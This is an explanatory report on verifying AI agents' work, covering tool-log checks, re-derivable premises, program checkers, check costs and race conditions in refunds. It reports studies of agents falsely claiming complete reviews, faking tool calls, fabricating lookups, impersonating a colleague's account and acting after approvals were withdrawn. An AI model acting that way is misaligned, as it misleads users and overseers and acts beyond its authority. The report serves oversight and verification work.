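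A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When it flagged 10% of conversations for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half its flags were false alarms. Both methods depend on wording, and about 20% to 25% of the verdicts flipped when Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style. A shop that can look up the refund doesn't need either method to check that claim, and Advani recommends checking the environment directly where the stakes are high.

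### Checking claims against the tool log

Some work, such as reviewing 50 contracts, changes no record that can be checked afterward, so the best evidence that an agent did it is the log of its tool calls. The shop can split the agent's report into separate claims and look in the log for a successful call that supports each one. "I checked your order" needs a call that read that order, and "I refunded $36.00" needs a refund call for that amount. A claim is an overclaim if the agent's own log shows that it did not do the work it reported.

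Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overclaim. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks: planning a software team's work from its backlog, checking mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Each task's files fit in every model's context window, so every model had room to read them all. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review.

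The researchers ran twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. They also planted defects in the files and recorded which defects each agent reported.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
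| Left files untouched and didn't disclose it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of these runs, the agent's report was misleading, either claiming full coverage (52.8%) or not mentioning the gap (27.5%). Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that disclosed the gap missed defects at an even higher rate, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

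A program computed the 67.9% from the transcripts. It counted a file as touched if a tool had returned at least one line unique to that file. The 80.4% also depends on a model's judgment, because Claude Opus 4.8 read each final report alongside the list of untouched files and classified the report's wording. This was an easier task than the one Advani gave the judges, since the program had already determined what the agent had read.

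Requiring only one line from each file is a very lenient test, because an agent could touch every file with a single search that returned one distinctive line from each. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. The test is lenient in the agents' favour because a targeted search is sometimes a sensible way to review files, and skipping some lines does not by itself make a claim of review an overclaim.

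All twelve models misled users in more than half of their incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, but in different ways. Opus 5 was never silent about a gap, but it claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 claimed full coverage in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in 54.

These rates don't apply to all agent work. An agent processing the return of one lamp, for example, has far less to skip. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could have biased the results against that model.

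In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are other agents that do part of the work. Requiring them increased the number of files touched. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The main agent also has to report on calls that its subagents made, so the log needs to cover the subagents too.

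The software that runs the tools should write the log and store it where the agent can't edit it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### What the developers report

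Developers now test their own models for false completion claims and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the usually low-severity misbehaviours of its coding agents. In one internal case, the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only assigned the known answer.

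The same card predicts about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work than with GPT-5.5, based on simulated ChatGPT conversations. But on OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Both results can be true because misrepresentation can fall by 30% in ordinary conversations and still be common in long reviews.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra when both used maximum reasoning effort. When a search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. OverclaimBench did not include Astra, so there is no outside figure for comparison.

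Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", according to Smyth and colleagues, and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Digital Applied (2026) summarises a test in the Fable 5 card where a model describes a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. But Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more willing to assert something it knows is false when asked to in a system prompt.

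On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled users in 40 of its 53 incomplete runs, or about 75%, far above 4.6%. A likely reason is that failing tests are visible in the session the model summarises, whereas an unread file doesn't show up unless the agent compares its list of files with the ones it opened. A program can easily make that comparison.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. A grader that sees only a convincing final report rewards the claim of completion as much as the work, and may even score a false claim above an admission of failure. They didn't test this explanation, but OpenAI blamed a similar cause for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change.

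### Opened but not understood

A log can show whether an agent opened a file, but not whether the agent understood it. The planted defects in OverclaimBench give a rough measure of how much this matters. Agents reported a defect 1.8% of the time when they hadn't read all the lines needed to identify it, and 83.2% of the time when they had. In the remaining 16.8% of those fully read cases, the log would show that the agent had read everything it needed, but the user would still not learn about the defect.

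The lamp refund can fail in the same way. The log might show that the agent successfully read the order, including the 10% discount, and then refunded $40.00. The agent's claim that it checked the order would be true, and its report of a $40.00 refund would match both the log and the payment company's ledger. The shop would find the error only by calculating the correct refund of $36.00 from the order and comparing it with the amount paid.

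## Which facts can be re-derived, and when the check is worth its cost

The shop can calculate $36.00 because it recorded the list prices and the amount the customer paid. It has no record of whether the customer would rather have a new lamp, so no program can look that up. Whether a premise can be re-derived depends on the premise and on how the shop keeps its records, not on how good the agent is.

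### Five conditions

A program can re-derive a premise, and the shop can rely on the result, if:

1. a record of the fact exists;
2. the checker can reach that record without the agent;
3. a programmer can write the step from the record to the fact as a computation;
4. the action names its objects exactly;
5. the list of premises is complete.

The price paid meets the first condition because the checkout software stores it, but the state of the lamp when it left the warehouse usually doesn't. If a customer says the lamp arrived scratched and nobody photographed it during packing, no program can find out who scratched it. A shop with many such complaints could start photographing lamps as it packs them. The shop created the return form in the refund check for a similar reason, to record which lamp the customer is sending back.

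A record can also exist where the checker can't reach it. Suppose a customer wants $8.00 back for return postage and uploads a photo of the receipt. The post office has a record of the sale, but the shop can't read it, so a checker would have to rely on the photo or on the agent's description of it. This problem often doesn't show up in experiments. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that benchmarks such as τ-bench check the state of the environment with access that a deployed system may lack. The airline gates that Reddy and colleagues tested could read the whole airline database, but a travel agency selling the same tickets probably can't.

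The third condition often fails because of a policy's wording. A program can check "Return within 30 days of delivery" by subtracting two dates, but it can't compute whether the lamp meets "Return in reasonable condition", even if the shop has a photo. A model could judge the condition from the photo, but its judgment can be wrong in the same way as the agent's.

Wang and colleagues describe a recorded run that illustrates the fourth condition. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" on the company chat's user administration page, sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A checker that searched the directory for "Alex Turner" would have found the agent's own account. If the original task had included an employee number, a checker could have compared it with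 the recipient's.

A deletion shows how the last condition can fail. Suppose an agent proposes deleting 1,204 customer accounts that nobody has used for two years. A program counts the accounts that meet the rule and also gets 1,204. But three of the customers are suing the company, so it has to keep their records. The deletion still passes every check because nobody put that premise on the list.

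No program can prove that a list of premises is complete. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring a checker's coverage as

coverage = required checks that ran before their deadline / all required checks

but a premise that nobody listed appears in neither number, so the company with the 1,204 accounts would report 100%. A more useful test is to go through past mistakes and see whether a premise on the list would have caught each of them.

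### Facts that pass and facts that fail

The table applies the first four conditions to seven facts. The fifth concerns the whole list, not any single fact.

| Fact | Record exists | Checker can reach it | Can be computed | Exact object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of a numbered account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Price paid for an item on an order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of rows a deletion would remove | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
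| Eligibility under a "reasonable condition" policy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Identity of a customer known only as Maria Silva | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the customer really wants | No | No | No | No |
| Whether a plan is a good one | No | No | No | No |

The shop can change some of these answers. If it replaces "reasonable condition" with "unopened box", and the warehouse records whether the box was open, a program can check eligibility. If Maria Silva logs in, the shop has a customer number and doesn't need to match names.

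Intent is harder to re-derive because the conversation records what the customer wrote, which is often good enough to act on but isn't the same as what they want. The shop could show a button labelled "Refund $36.00 to my card" and store the click. The check could then look up the click instead of inferring intent from the conversation, though a customer can click without reading.

A plan usually contains some facts that a program can check, such as a budget, the stock in a warehouse or a delivery date. A person or a model has to judge the rest. A model in a fresh context suits this job better than the agent that wrote the plan, given the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured.

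### Bounds, invariants and samples

If a program can't compute the right value, it may still be able to compute limits on it. Suppose the shop has lost a month of its discount records. It still knows that nobody pays more than the list price, so the refund for the lamp must be between zero and $40.00. Checking against this range catches a misplaced decimal point that turns $40.00 into $400.00, but it doesn't catch a $40.00 refund to a customer who bought the lamp at a discount.

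An invariant is a statement that must stay true whatever the correct values are. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, the debits of every transaction must equal its credits. Suppose an agent should refund a customer $36.00. If it records $40.00 leaving the cash account but only $36.00 against sales, a program can reject the entry without looking up the correct refund. But if the agent records $40.00 on both sides, the books balance and the customer still gets $4.00 too much. An invariant catches only inconsistent numbers, so it misses an error that the agent repeats everywhere.

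Random samples suit large batches where checking every item is impractical. Small samples often miss rare errors, as with the spreadsheet rows in the file cleanup, but the shop can improve its chances of finding the expensive ones by making each item's chance of selection proportional to its value, as auditors sometimes do. Suppose an agent proposes 999 refunds of $36.00 and one of $36,000. Ten refunds picked at random will include the large one 1% of the time. The large refund makes up about half of the total value, so ten draws weighted by value will miss it only about once in a thousand batches.

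The checker must pick its sample after the agent has submitted the batch. Otherwise the agent, or an attacker steering it, could put the errors in items outside the sample.

### Answers that come with a certificate

Some answers are hard to find and easy to check. Suppose a business customer has 40 open invoices and sends the shop a single payment of $212.35. An agent has to work out which invoices the payment covers. There are about a trillion possible combinations, but if the agent names three invoices, a checker only has to look up their amounts and add them:

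$36.00 + $81.40 + $94.95 = $212.35

The list of invoice numbers is a certificate, an extra piece of output that makes an answer easy to check. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey of this method, describes it as moving trust from a complex program to a simple validator. Although the agent shouldn't supply the order number or the tolerance in the refund check, it can safely supply the certificate because the validator tests every part of it. However, the certificate proves only that these three invoices add up to the payment. Another combination might add up to the same amount, and the customer may have meant to pay those invoices instead.

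The survey uses sorting to show what a good certificate contains. A program that sorts 36.00, 22.95, 40.00 into 22.95, 36.00, 40.00 also returns 2, 1, 3, the original position of each number. The validator checks that the output is in order, that each number matches the one at its listed position in the input, and that no position occurs twice. Without the positions, a program could return 22.95, 22.95, 40.00, which is in order but has lost 36.00. Detecting that from the two lists alone takes about as much work as sorting, while checking with the positions takes work proportional to the length of the list.

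Negative answers are harder to certify. If the agent reports that no combination of invoices matches the payment, it has no equally simple evidence to offer. The survey describes the same imbalance in satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Those values are enough to certify a "yes", while a "no" requires a proof that a program can check step by step but that may be extremely long. The shop may have to run its own search or accept that it can't confirm the agent's "no match".

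A checker can have bugs too. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes formal proofs of checkers' correctness, and the work uncovered an error in LEDA, a software library of algorithms. One of LEDA's checkers, a short program written by specialists, tested solutions to matching problems, such as assigning clerks to shifts they can work. It didn't test that the pairs in a solution were permitted, so it could have accepted a clerk on a shift she can't work.

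### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A random check can take much less computation than recomputing a result and be almost as reliable. For example, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test in 1977 for whether someone has multiplied two matrices (tables of numbers) correctly. Alexandrova and Lei's lecture notes, *CSE525* (2013), give the method and the proof.

Suppose the rows of A are two orders, one for two lamps and a shade, the other for one lamp and three shades. The columns of B are a normal price list and a sale price list. The product of A and B gives the cost of each order under each list. An agent claims that the product is C:

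```
A = | 2  1 |     B = | 40  36 |     C = | 105  92 |
    | 1  3 |         | 25  20 |         | 125  96 |
```

The 125 is wrong, because one lamp and three shades cost $40 + $75 = $115. Freivalds' test finds this without calculating the product. The checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times *r*. If C is correct, A(B*r*) and C*r* are always equal. There are four possible choices of *r* here:

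| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No difference |
| (1, 0) | (105, 115) | (105, 125) | Error found |
| (0, 1) | (92, 96) | (92, 96) | No difference |
| (1, 1) | (197, 211) | (197, 221) | Error found |

Two of the four choices reveal the error, so one trial finds it half the time. The proof shows that the chance is never lower than that, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, at least one entry of D, say *d*ᵢⱼ, isn't zero. The test misses the error only if every entry of D*r* is zero, including the one in row *i*:

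*d*ᵢ₁*r*₁ + *d*ᵢ₂*r*₂ + … + *d*ᵢₙ*r*ₙ = 0

Once the other entries of *r* are fixed, at most one value of *r*ⱼ can make the sum zero, because *d*ᵢⱼ isn't zero. The checker picks 0 or 1 for *r*ⱼ with equal probability, so it picks that value at most half the time.

After *k* independent trials, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/2ᵏ. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. One trial needs three products of a matrix and a column, or about three million multiplications. Twenty trials take about 60 million and miss an error less than one time in a million. A single trial can give a similar result if the checker picks each entry of *r* from a million values instead of two.

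The test never rejects a correct product, but it depends on the agent not knowing *r* in advance. An agent that knew the checker would use (0, 1) could put anything in the first column of C and still pass.

Alexandrova and Lei use a similar trick to check whether two distant databases are equal, which matters if an agent has just copied one of them. One computer treats its whole database as a single huge number, divides it by a random prime, and sends the prime and the remainder to the other, which does the same division and compares the remainders. For example, dividing 9,495 and 9,995 by 7 leaves remainders of 3 and 6, so the numbers can't be equal. The check would miss the difference only if the prime were 2 or 5, because those are the only primes that divide 500, the difference between the two numbers.

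Two computers can compare their one-gigabyte databases by exchanging only about 15 bytes, with a chance of missing a difference below two in a million, according to the formula in the notes. Both computers still have to read all their data, so the method reduces only the amount they send.

### Blum and Kannan's program checkers

Freivalds' test is one of a wider family of methods that Blum and Kannan (1989) called program checkers in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* uses matrix multiplication to explain why such checkers are useful. The fastest algorithms need complicated code, which tends to have bugs, but a programmer can still use that code if a simple checker can test each result.

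Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, quote Blum's original definition. A checker receives a program P, one particular input and a confidence level *k*, and it may run P on other inputs as well. It has to satisfy two requirements:

- If P is right on every input, the checker answers CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
- If P is wrong on this input, the checker answers BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

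If program P is right on this input but wrong on others, the definition allows either verdict. A verdict of CORRECT therefore applies only to this result, not to the program in general. Similarly, a shop checking a refund needs to know whether that particular refund is correct.

Every problem that a computer can solve has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program for the problem and compares the answers. The refund check is one of these. Kompella and Adleman require a useful checker to be much faster than solving the problem, because checking takes extra computation. Solving the refund problem takes only three database reads and a little arithmetic, so the trivial checker is adequate.

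Their own example is modular exponentiation, which encryption systems use. The program has to find the remainder when *a*ᵇ is divided by *m*. The checker relies on the fact that

*a*ᵇ × *a*ᶠ = *a*ᵇ⁺ᶠ

also holds for the remainders. Suppose the program claims that 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The checker picks a random *f*, say 2, and asks the program for 3² and 3⁷. It gets remainders of 2 and 3, which are right. But 4 × 2 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1, not 3, so the program has a bug. The correct remainder for 3⁵ is 5, which passes, since 5 × 2 = 10 leaves 3.

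A consistently wrong program could pass this test. If it used 2 in place of 3 throughout, it would also return 4 for the first question, and its answers would be consistent with each other because 2⁵ × 2² = 2⁷. Kompella and Adleman's checker therefore tests the simplest cases directly, such as whether the program returns 3 for 3¹, then works up to larger exponents before it relies on the program's answers.

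The lamp agent is wrong in this consistent way. Asked for the refund on both lamps, it would probably propose $80.00, exactly twice $40.00. A checker that only compared the agent's answers with each other would find nothing. It needs at least one figure from outside, and here the total on the order is enough. If the customer returned everything, the refunds would have to add up to the $94.95 the customer paid, but the agent's amounts would come to

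$40.00 + $40.00 + $25.50 = $105.50

This exposes the error without a rule for dividing the discount among the items, but it takes extra calls to the agent. The definition of a program checker also assumes that P is a fixed function, whereas an agent may answer the same question differently the next time. Its other answers are therefore weaker evidence about how it arrived at the $40.00.

*Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) studies the case where one of two programs is sure to be right, and notes that any answer they agree on must then be correct. A team that treats agreement between the agent and the gate as proof is likewise assuming that one of them is sure to be right.

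### Re-checking the beliefs behind 95 failed runs

These methods work for checking numbers and records, but many agent failures have other causes. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems working on research questions and programming tasks. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure and listed the controls that could have observed and acted on it.

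In 68 of the runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One such agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Re-checking beliefs against the environment would have addressed the problem in 41 of the 95 runs (43%), and it was the most direct remedy in 17 of them. But 40 of the 95 runs (42%) began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and looking up the facts again often can't help in those cases. Another 25 runs began with a fabrication, such as an agent reporting a lookup it had never done. Wang and colleagues found that a rule against storing any claim without a source would have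 been the most direct remedy for most of those.

A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored could in principle catch the error in more runs, 70 (74%). This is a serious point in favour of model-based checking, but a judge can have the evidence of an error and still miss it. Advani's judges could read the whole conversation and did little better than guessing. A program that compares two numbers is much less likely to miss a difference between them.

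All these percentages are rough. Claude, Anthropic's model, made the annotations by following a written protocol, and Wang and colleagues had no measure of how well human annotators would agree. In the 88 runs where humans had labelled the decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin within one step of it 59% of the time. The two labels differ slightly in meaning, since an early fault can lead to a later decisive mistake. More importantly, the researchers judged whether each control would have reached the error without rerunning any agent with the control in place. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the 43% may not apply to refunds, payments or deletions.

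In the 88 runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through and took two-thirds of the run to surface. A check just before the action prevents the harm, but by then the agent has done most of its work on a false premise. For a long job, it may take less work overall to re-check an important fact when it first enters the plan and again just before the action.

### Working out whether a check pays

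A check is worth running if the losses it prevents, on average, exceed what it costs:

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *D*

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of proposed actions that are wrong | 0.02 |
| *d* | Share of wrong actions that the check stops | 0.9 |
| *L* | Loss from a wrong action that goes through | varies |
| *c* | Cost of running the check once | $0.01 |
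| *f* | Share of correct actions that the check blocks | 0.01 |
| *D* | Cost of each false alarm, such as a clerk's time | $5.00 |

The left side is the average saving per action. With the example values, it is 0.018 × *L*. The right side is

$0.01 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $5.00 = $0.059

or about six cents per action. If an error costs $200, the check saves $3.60 per action and is clearly worth it. If an error costs $0.50, the check saves $0.009 and loses about five cents each time. The two sides are equal when an error costs about $3.28.

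The lamp is only just above that. Stopping a $4.00 error saves an average of 7.2 cents per refund, so the shop gains 1.3 cents. But *L* should be the loss minus the cost of fixing the mistake. If the agent corrects the amount itself, the fix costs almost nothing. If a clerk handles each blocked refund at $5.00 apiece, the shop spends more on fixing the error than it would have lost.

Nearly five of the six cents come from false alarms, so making the program run faster would save little. Wang and colleagues cite a study of models that approve payments, in which a rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the models' votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. With the other example values unchanged, an error would have to cost about $3 to justify counting sources and about $21 to justify counting votes.

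The value for *d* is probably the easiest to overestimate. A gate that compares a price with the order may catch nearly every wrong price, but a refund can go wrong in other ways. If *p* includes all of those errors, *d* must be the share of all of them that the gate catches. Using the 43% from Wang and colleagues' study as a crude substitute for 0.9 raises the break-even loss to about $6.86, and checking the lamp would no longer be worth the cost.

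Existing checks also reduce the value of a new one. Wang and colleagues write the chance that two checks both miss an error as

Pr(M₁) × Pr(M₂ | M₁)

where M₁ and M₂ are the events that the first and second check miss it. The second factor is the miss rate among errors that the first check has already missed, which may be far above the second check's usual rate. Suppose the first check misses 30% of wrong actions, and the second misses half of those. For a $200 error, the second check then saves 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $200 = $0.60 per action, compared with the $3.60 of a single check that stops 90% of all errors. That is still ten times its cost.

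A simple safeguard in the tool can have a similar effect. In LIMBO, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, agents often sent the same write twice. An idempotency key, a code that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request, reduced the rate of duplicates from 28% to 4%, so a check for duplicates would have one-seventh as many errors to find.

Nobody knows *p* precisely for rare disasters, but a rough guess is usually enough. If one deletion in 10,000 is wrong and the loss is $1 million, a check that stops 90% of such errors is worth $90 per deletion. A small company like PocketOS might reasonably pay more, because that figure is based on the average loss, and a single bad deletion could put the company out of business.

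### Delay and the labour of writing rules

The rule leaves out two costs. One is delay, which affects every action, including the correct ones. A refund can wait a second or an hour without much harm. When an agent trades currency, the price may change within a second, so the company should add the average cost of the delay to the right side of the rule.

The other cost is labour. Someone has to write down the premises, turn them into code, test the code and keep it up to date. If this costs *M* dollars a month and the check runs on *N* actions a month, it adds *M*/*N* dollars to the cost of each action. Computing is rarely the main expense, as the cheap airline rules in *NOMOS* showed. People still have to decide what the policy means and read any rules that a model drafts. Otherwise the shop may end up with a gate that mostly blocks correct calls, like one that Reddy and colleagues built.

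Suppose the refund check takes 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, or $2,000. If each error costs $200, the shop recovers that money after about 565 refunds. If each error costs $4.00, as in the lamp example, recovering it takes about 154,000 refunds, or more than 25 years at 500 a month. A shop whose refunds are mostly small would do better to set a fixed refund limit and send anything above it to a clerk.

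The shop can use the same refund check for several agents, so it doesn't have to repeat the work of writing one. Kompella and Adleman note that a program checker doesn't have to be rewritten to check a different program for the same problem. Likewise, the refund check still works after the shop replaces the agent's model, because the check depends only on the order and the policy. The shop does have to update the check when it changes how orders work or what the policy says, for example when it introduces a "buy two, get one free" offer.

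## When the source of truth is wrong, out of date or writable by the agent

A checker can calculate a refund correctly from the order record and still approve money that the shop doesn't owe. Someone may have changed the order since the checker read it, the agent may be able to edit the record, or the record may have been wrong from the start.

### Four seconds between the check and the payment

Suppose a customer asks for the lamp refund by email and also in a chat, so two agents work on the same return.

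| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The checker finds no earlier refund and approves the first agent's $36.00 |
| 10:00:02 | The second agent, with its own approval, pays the customer $36.00 |
| 10:00:04 | The first agent's payment runs, and the customer has $72.00 |

Both approvals were correct when the checker gave them. The approvals in the refund check last 60 seconds, so the expiry time didn't help.

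A program can check a fact and then act on it after it has changed. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The problem is much older than language models, but agents can lengthen the time between the check and the action because they may plan, call other tools or wait for a person in between.

Lilienthal and Hong describe *Mind the Gap* (2025) as the first study of this error in language-model agents. They wrote 66 tasks and tried three defences together: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools. The share of executed runs with the weakness fell from 12% to 8%. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, listed only two papers on the subject. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies a very short gap, in which a web page changes after an agent has picked a button and before it clicks.

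### Making the check part of the write

The shop can close the gap in its own database with a conditional write, in which the database tests a condition and makes the change in one indivisible step:

```
UPDATE returns
SET    refunded = 36.00
WHERE  return_id = 'R-5521' AND refunded = 0.00
```

The shop's software runs this before it sends any money. The second agent's update succeeds at 10:00:02. At 10:00:04, the first agent's update changes nothing because the field contains $36.00, so the software doesn't send the payment.

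A version number gives similar protection without the checker having to list the relevant facts. Every change to the return raises its version, and a write succeeds only if the version is still the one the checker read. This also prevents lost updates, which *S-Bus* (2026) describes for agents that share data. Without the version check, one agent could refund the lamp while another refunds the shade, both having read a refunded total of zero. If one writes $36.00 and the other overwrites it with $22.95, the shop has paid $58.95, but every later check on that order would start from the wrong total.

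The shop can also use a lock. The software locks the return, reads it, records the refund and then releases the lock. Other programs have to wait until then to change the return.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, using 16 operations such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting someone access. In most trials, a second program made a change between the check and the write. Half of these changes made the operation unsafe and half were harmless.

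| Method | Unsafe writes | Safe writes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version number | 0% | 36.4% |
| Condition inside the write | 0% | 0% |
| Lock | 0% | 0% |

The version number check blocked 80% of the writes that followed a harmless change. In the shop, it would block a refund because a clerk had added a note to the return.

The separate check did no better than no check only because the test forced every change into the gap between the check and the write. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of writes after a separate check were unsafe, compared with 66.0% of unchecked writes in one busy setting. The check ran just before the write, so the gap usually lasted less than a millisecond. A shop that can't use conditional writes therefore gets most of the benefit by checking immediately before it pays, instead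 of when the agent makes its proposal. This protects less well against someone who deliberately triggers duplicate refunds, because they can keep trying until one lands in the gap.

The version number should come from the software that read the record, not from the agent. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the agent wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, miscopied the number in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number matched the record's new version, so the write went through. There were no unsafe writes when the software stored the number itself. Stronger models may copy numbers more reliably, but there is no reason to make them do it.

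### Conditions that depend on several records

A conditional write checks only the facts in its condition. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval, and the conditional write blocked none of them.

Adding the missing fact to the check may not be enough if that fact is in another table. In one test, an agent deleted a file while another program was adding a reference to it. A new condition allowed the deletion only if no references existed, but the agent still deleted the file in all 100 trials where the two operations overlapped, because the check couldn't detect a reference that was still being added. When both programs had to lock the file's record first, there were no unsafe deletions.

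The lamp refund has the same problem if the shop stores each refund as a separate entry. Two agents can both look for earlier refunds, find none, and each add one. Every program that pays refunds therefore has to lock the return before it reads the refund history, because even one old script that skips the lock makes duplicate refunds possible again.

Locks work poorly when an agent holds them for its whole task. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that classical database methods assume transactions finish quickly. If an agent locks an order and thinks for five minutes, the clerks have to wait. If it takes no lock and finds at the end that the version has changed, it may have wasted its work. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking before reading when wasted model calls are the bigger problem. A refund doesn't require this choice, because the agent can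 reason without a lock, and the shop's software can lock the order for a few milliseconds during the final check and write.

An agent whose action is blocked may try again. Zheng and colleagues studied cases where no retry was safe. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record, retried 48.2% of the time. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message included the failed condition and the current value. The shop's message should therefore read "this return already has a $36.00 refund" instead of "version conflict".

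### Approvals that someone has withdrawn

Permission can also go out of date. A manager may approve a refund and then withdraw the approval without changing the order, so a version check on the order still passes.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested how agents respond to such changes. Each agent had instructions to act only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, the owner of a record withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended in an unauthorised action.

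| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 25 | 30 |
| A notice of the change | 1 | 0 |
| A tool for looking up the current status | 2 | 22 |

Both models obeyed a notice almost every time. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than Sonnet, because Sol used it after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in only 12. But an approval can lapse after the agent last checks it, so even a careful agent can't replace a check at the moment of the write. When the service made that check, it let no unauthorised action through. This result was by design, because the service applied the same rule as the scoring program.

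Checking each fact separately can also go wrong. Suppose Ana approves a refund for an undamaged lamp. The warehouse then records that the lamp is broken, and Ben approves a refund for a broken lamp but later withdraws his approval. If a checker looks for any active approval, and then for any approval that matches the lamp's current condition, it will find Ana's and then Ben's. Both checks pass, even though no active approval covers a broken lamp. The checker has to find one approval that passes every test.

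Similar failures have happened in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for three agent products. In five, an approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. Thirteen of the 17 concern one product, so they don't show how common the problem is. *Guarded Commits* (2026) adds that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved or under which version of the policy. It proposes storing those details and comparing them with the action just before it runs.

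### When the payment company is outside the shop

The shop can't lock the payment company's ledger or include the payment in its own conditional write. If it records the refund first, the payment may fail. If it pays first, its software may crash before recording the refund.

The usual approach is to reserve the refund before paying it. A conditional write changes the return from "open" to "refund pending", and only the program that made this change may send the payment. The shop marks the return as refunded once the company's ledger shows the payment. If the program crashes in between, the return stays pending, and someone checks the ledger before trying again.

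An idempotency key makes the retry safe only if it identifies the debt rather than the request. If each of the two agents creates its own key, the company treats them as two different refunds and pays both. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent rewrites its request when it retries, so a key computed from the original request may not match. They also note that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat payments it has already made. The shop's software should therefore build the key from the return number and the item. The key still can't stop a clerk from refunding the same lamp in cash.

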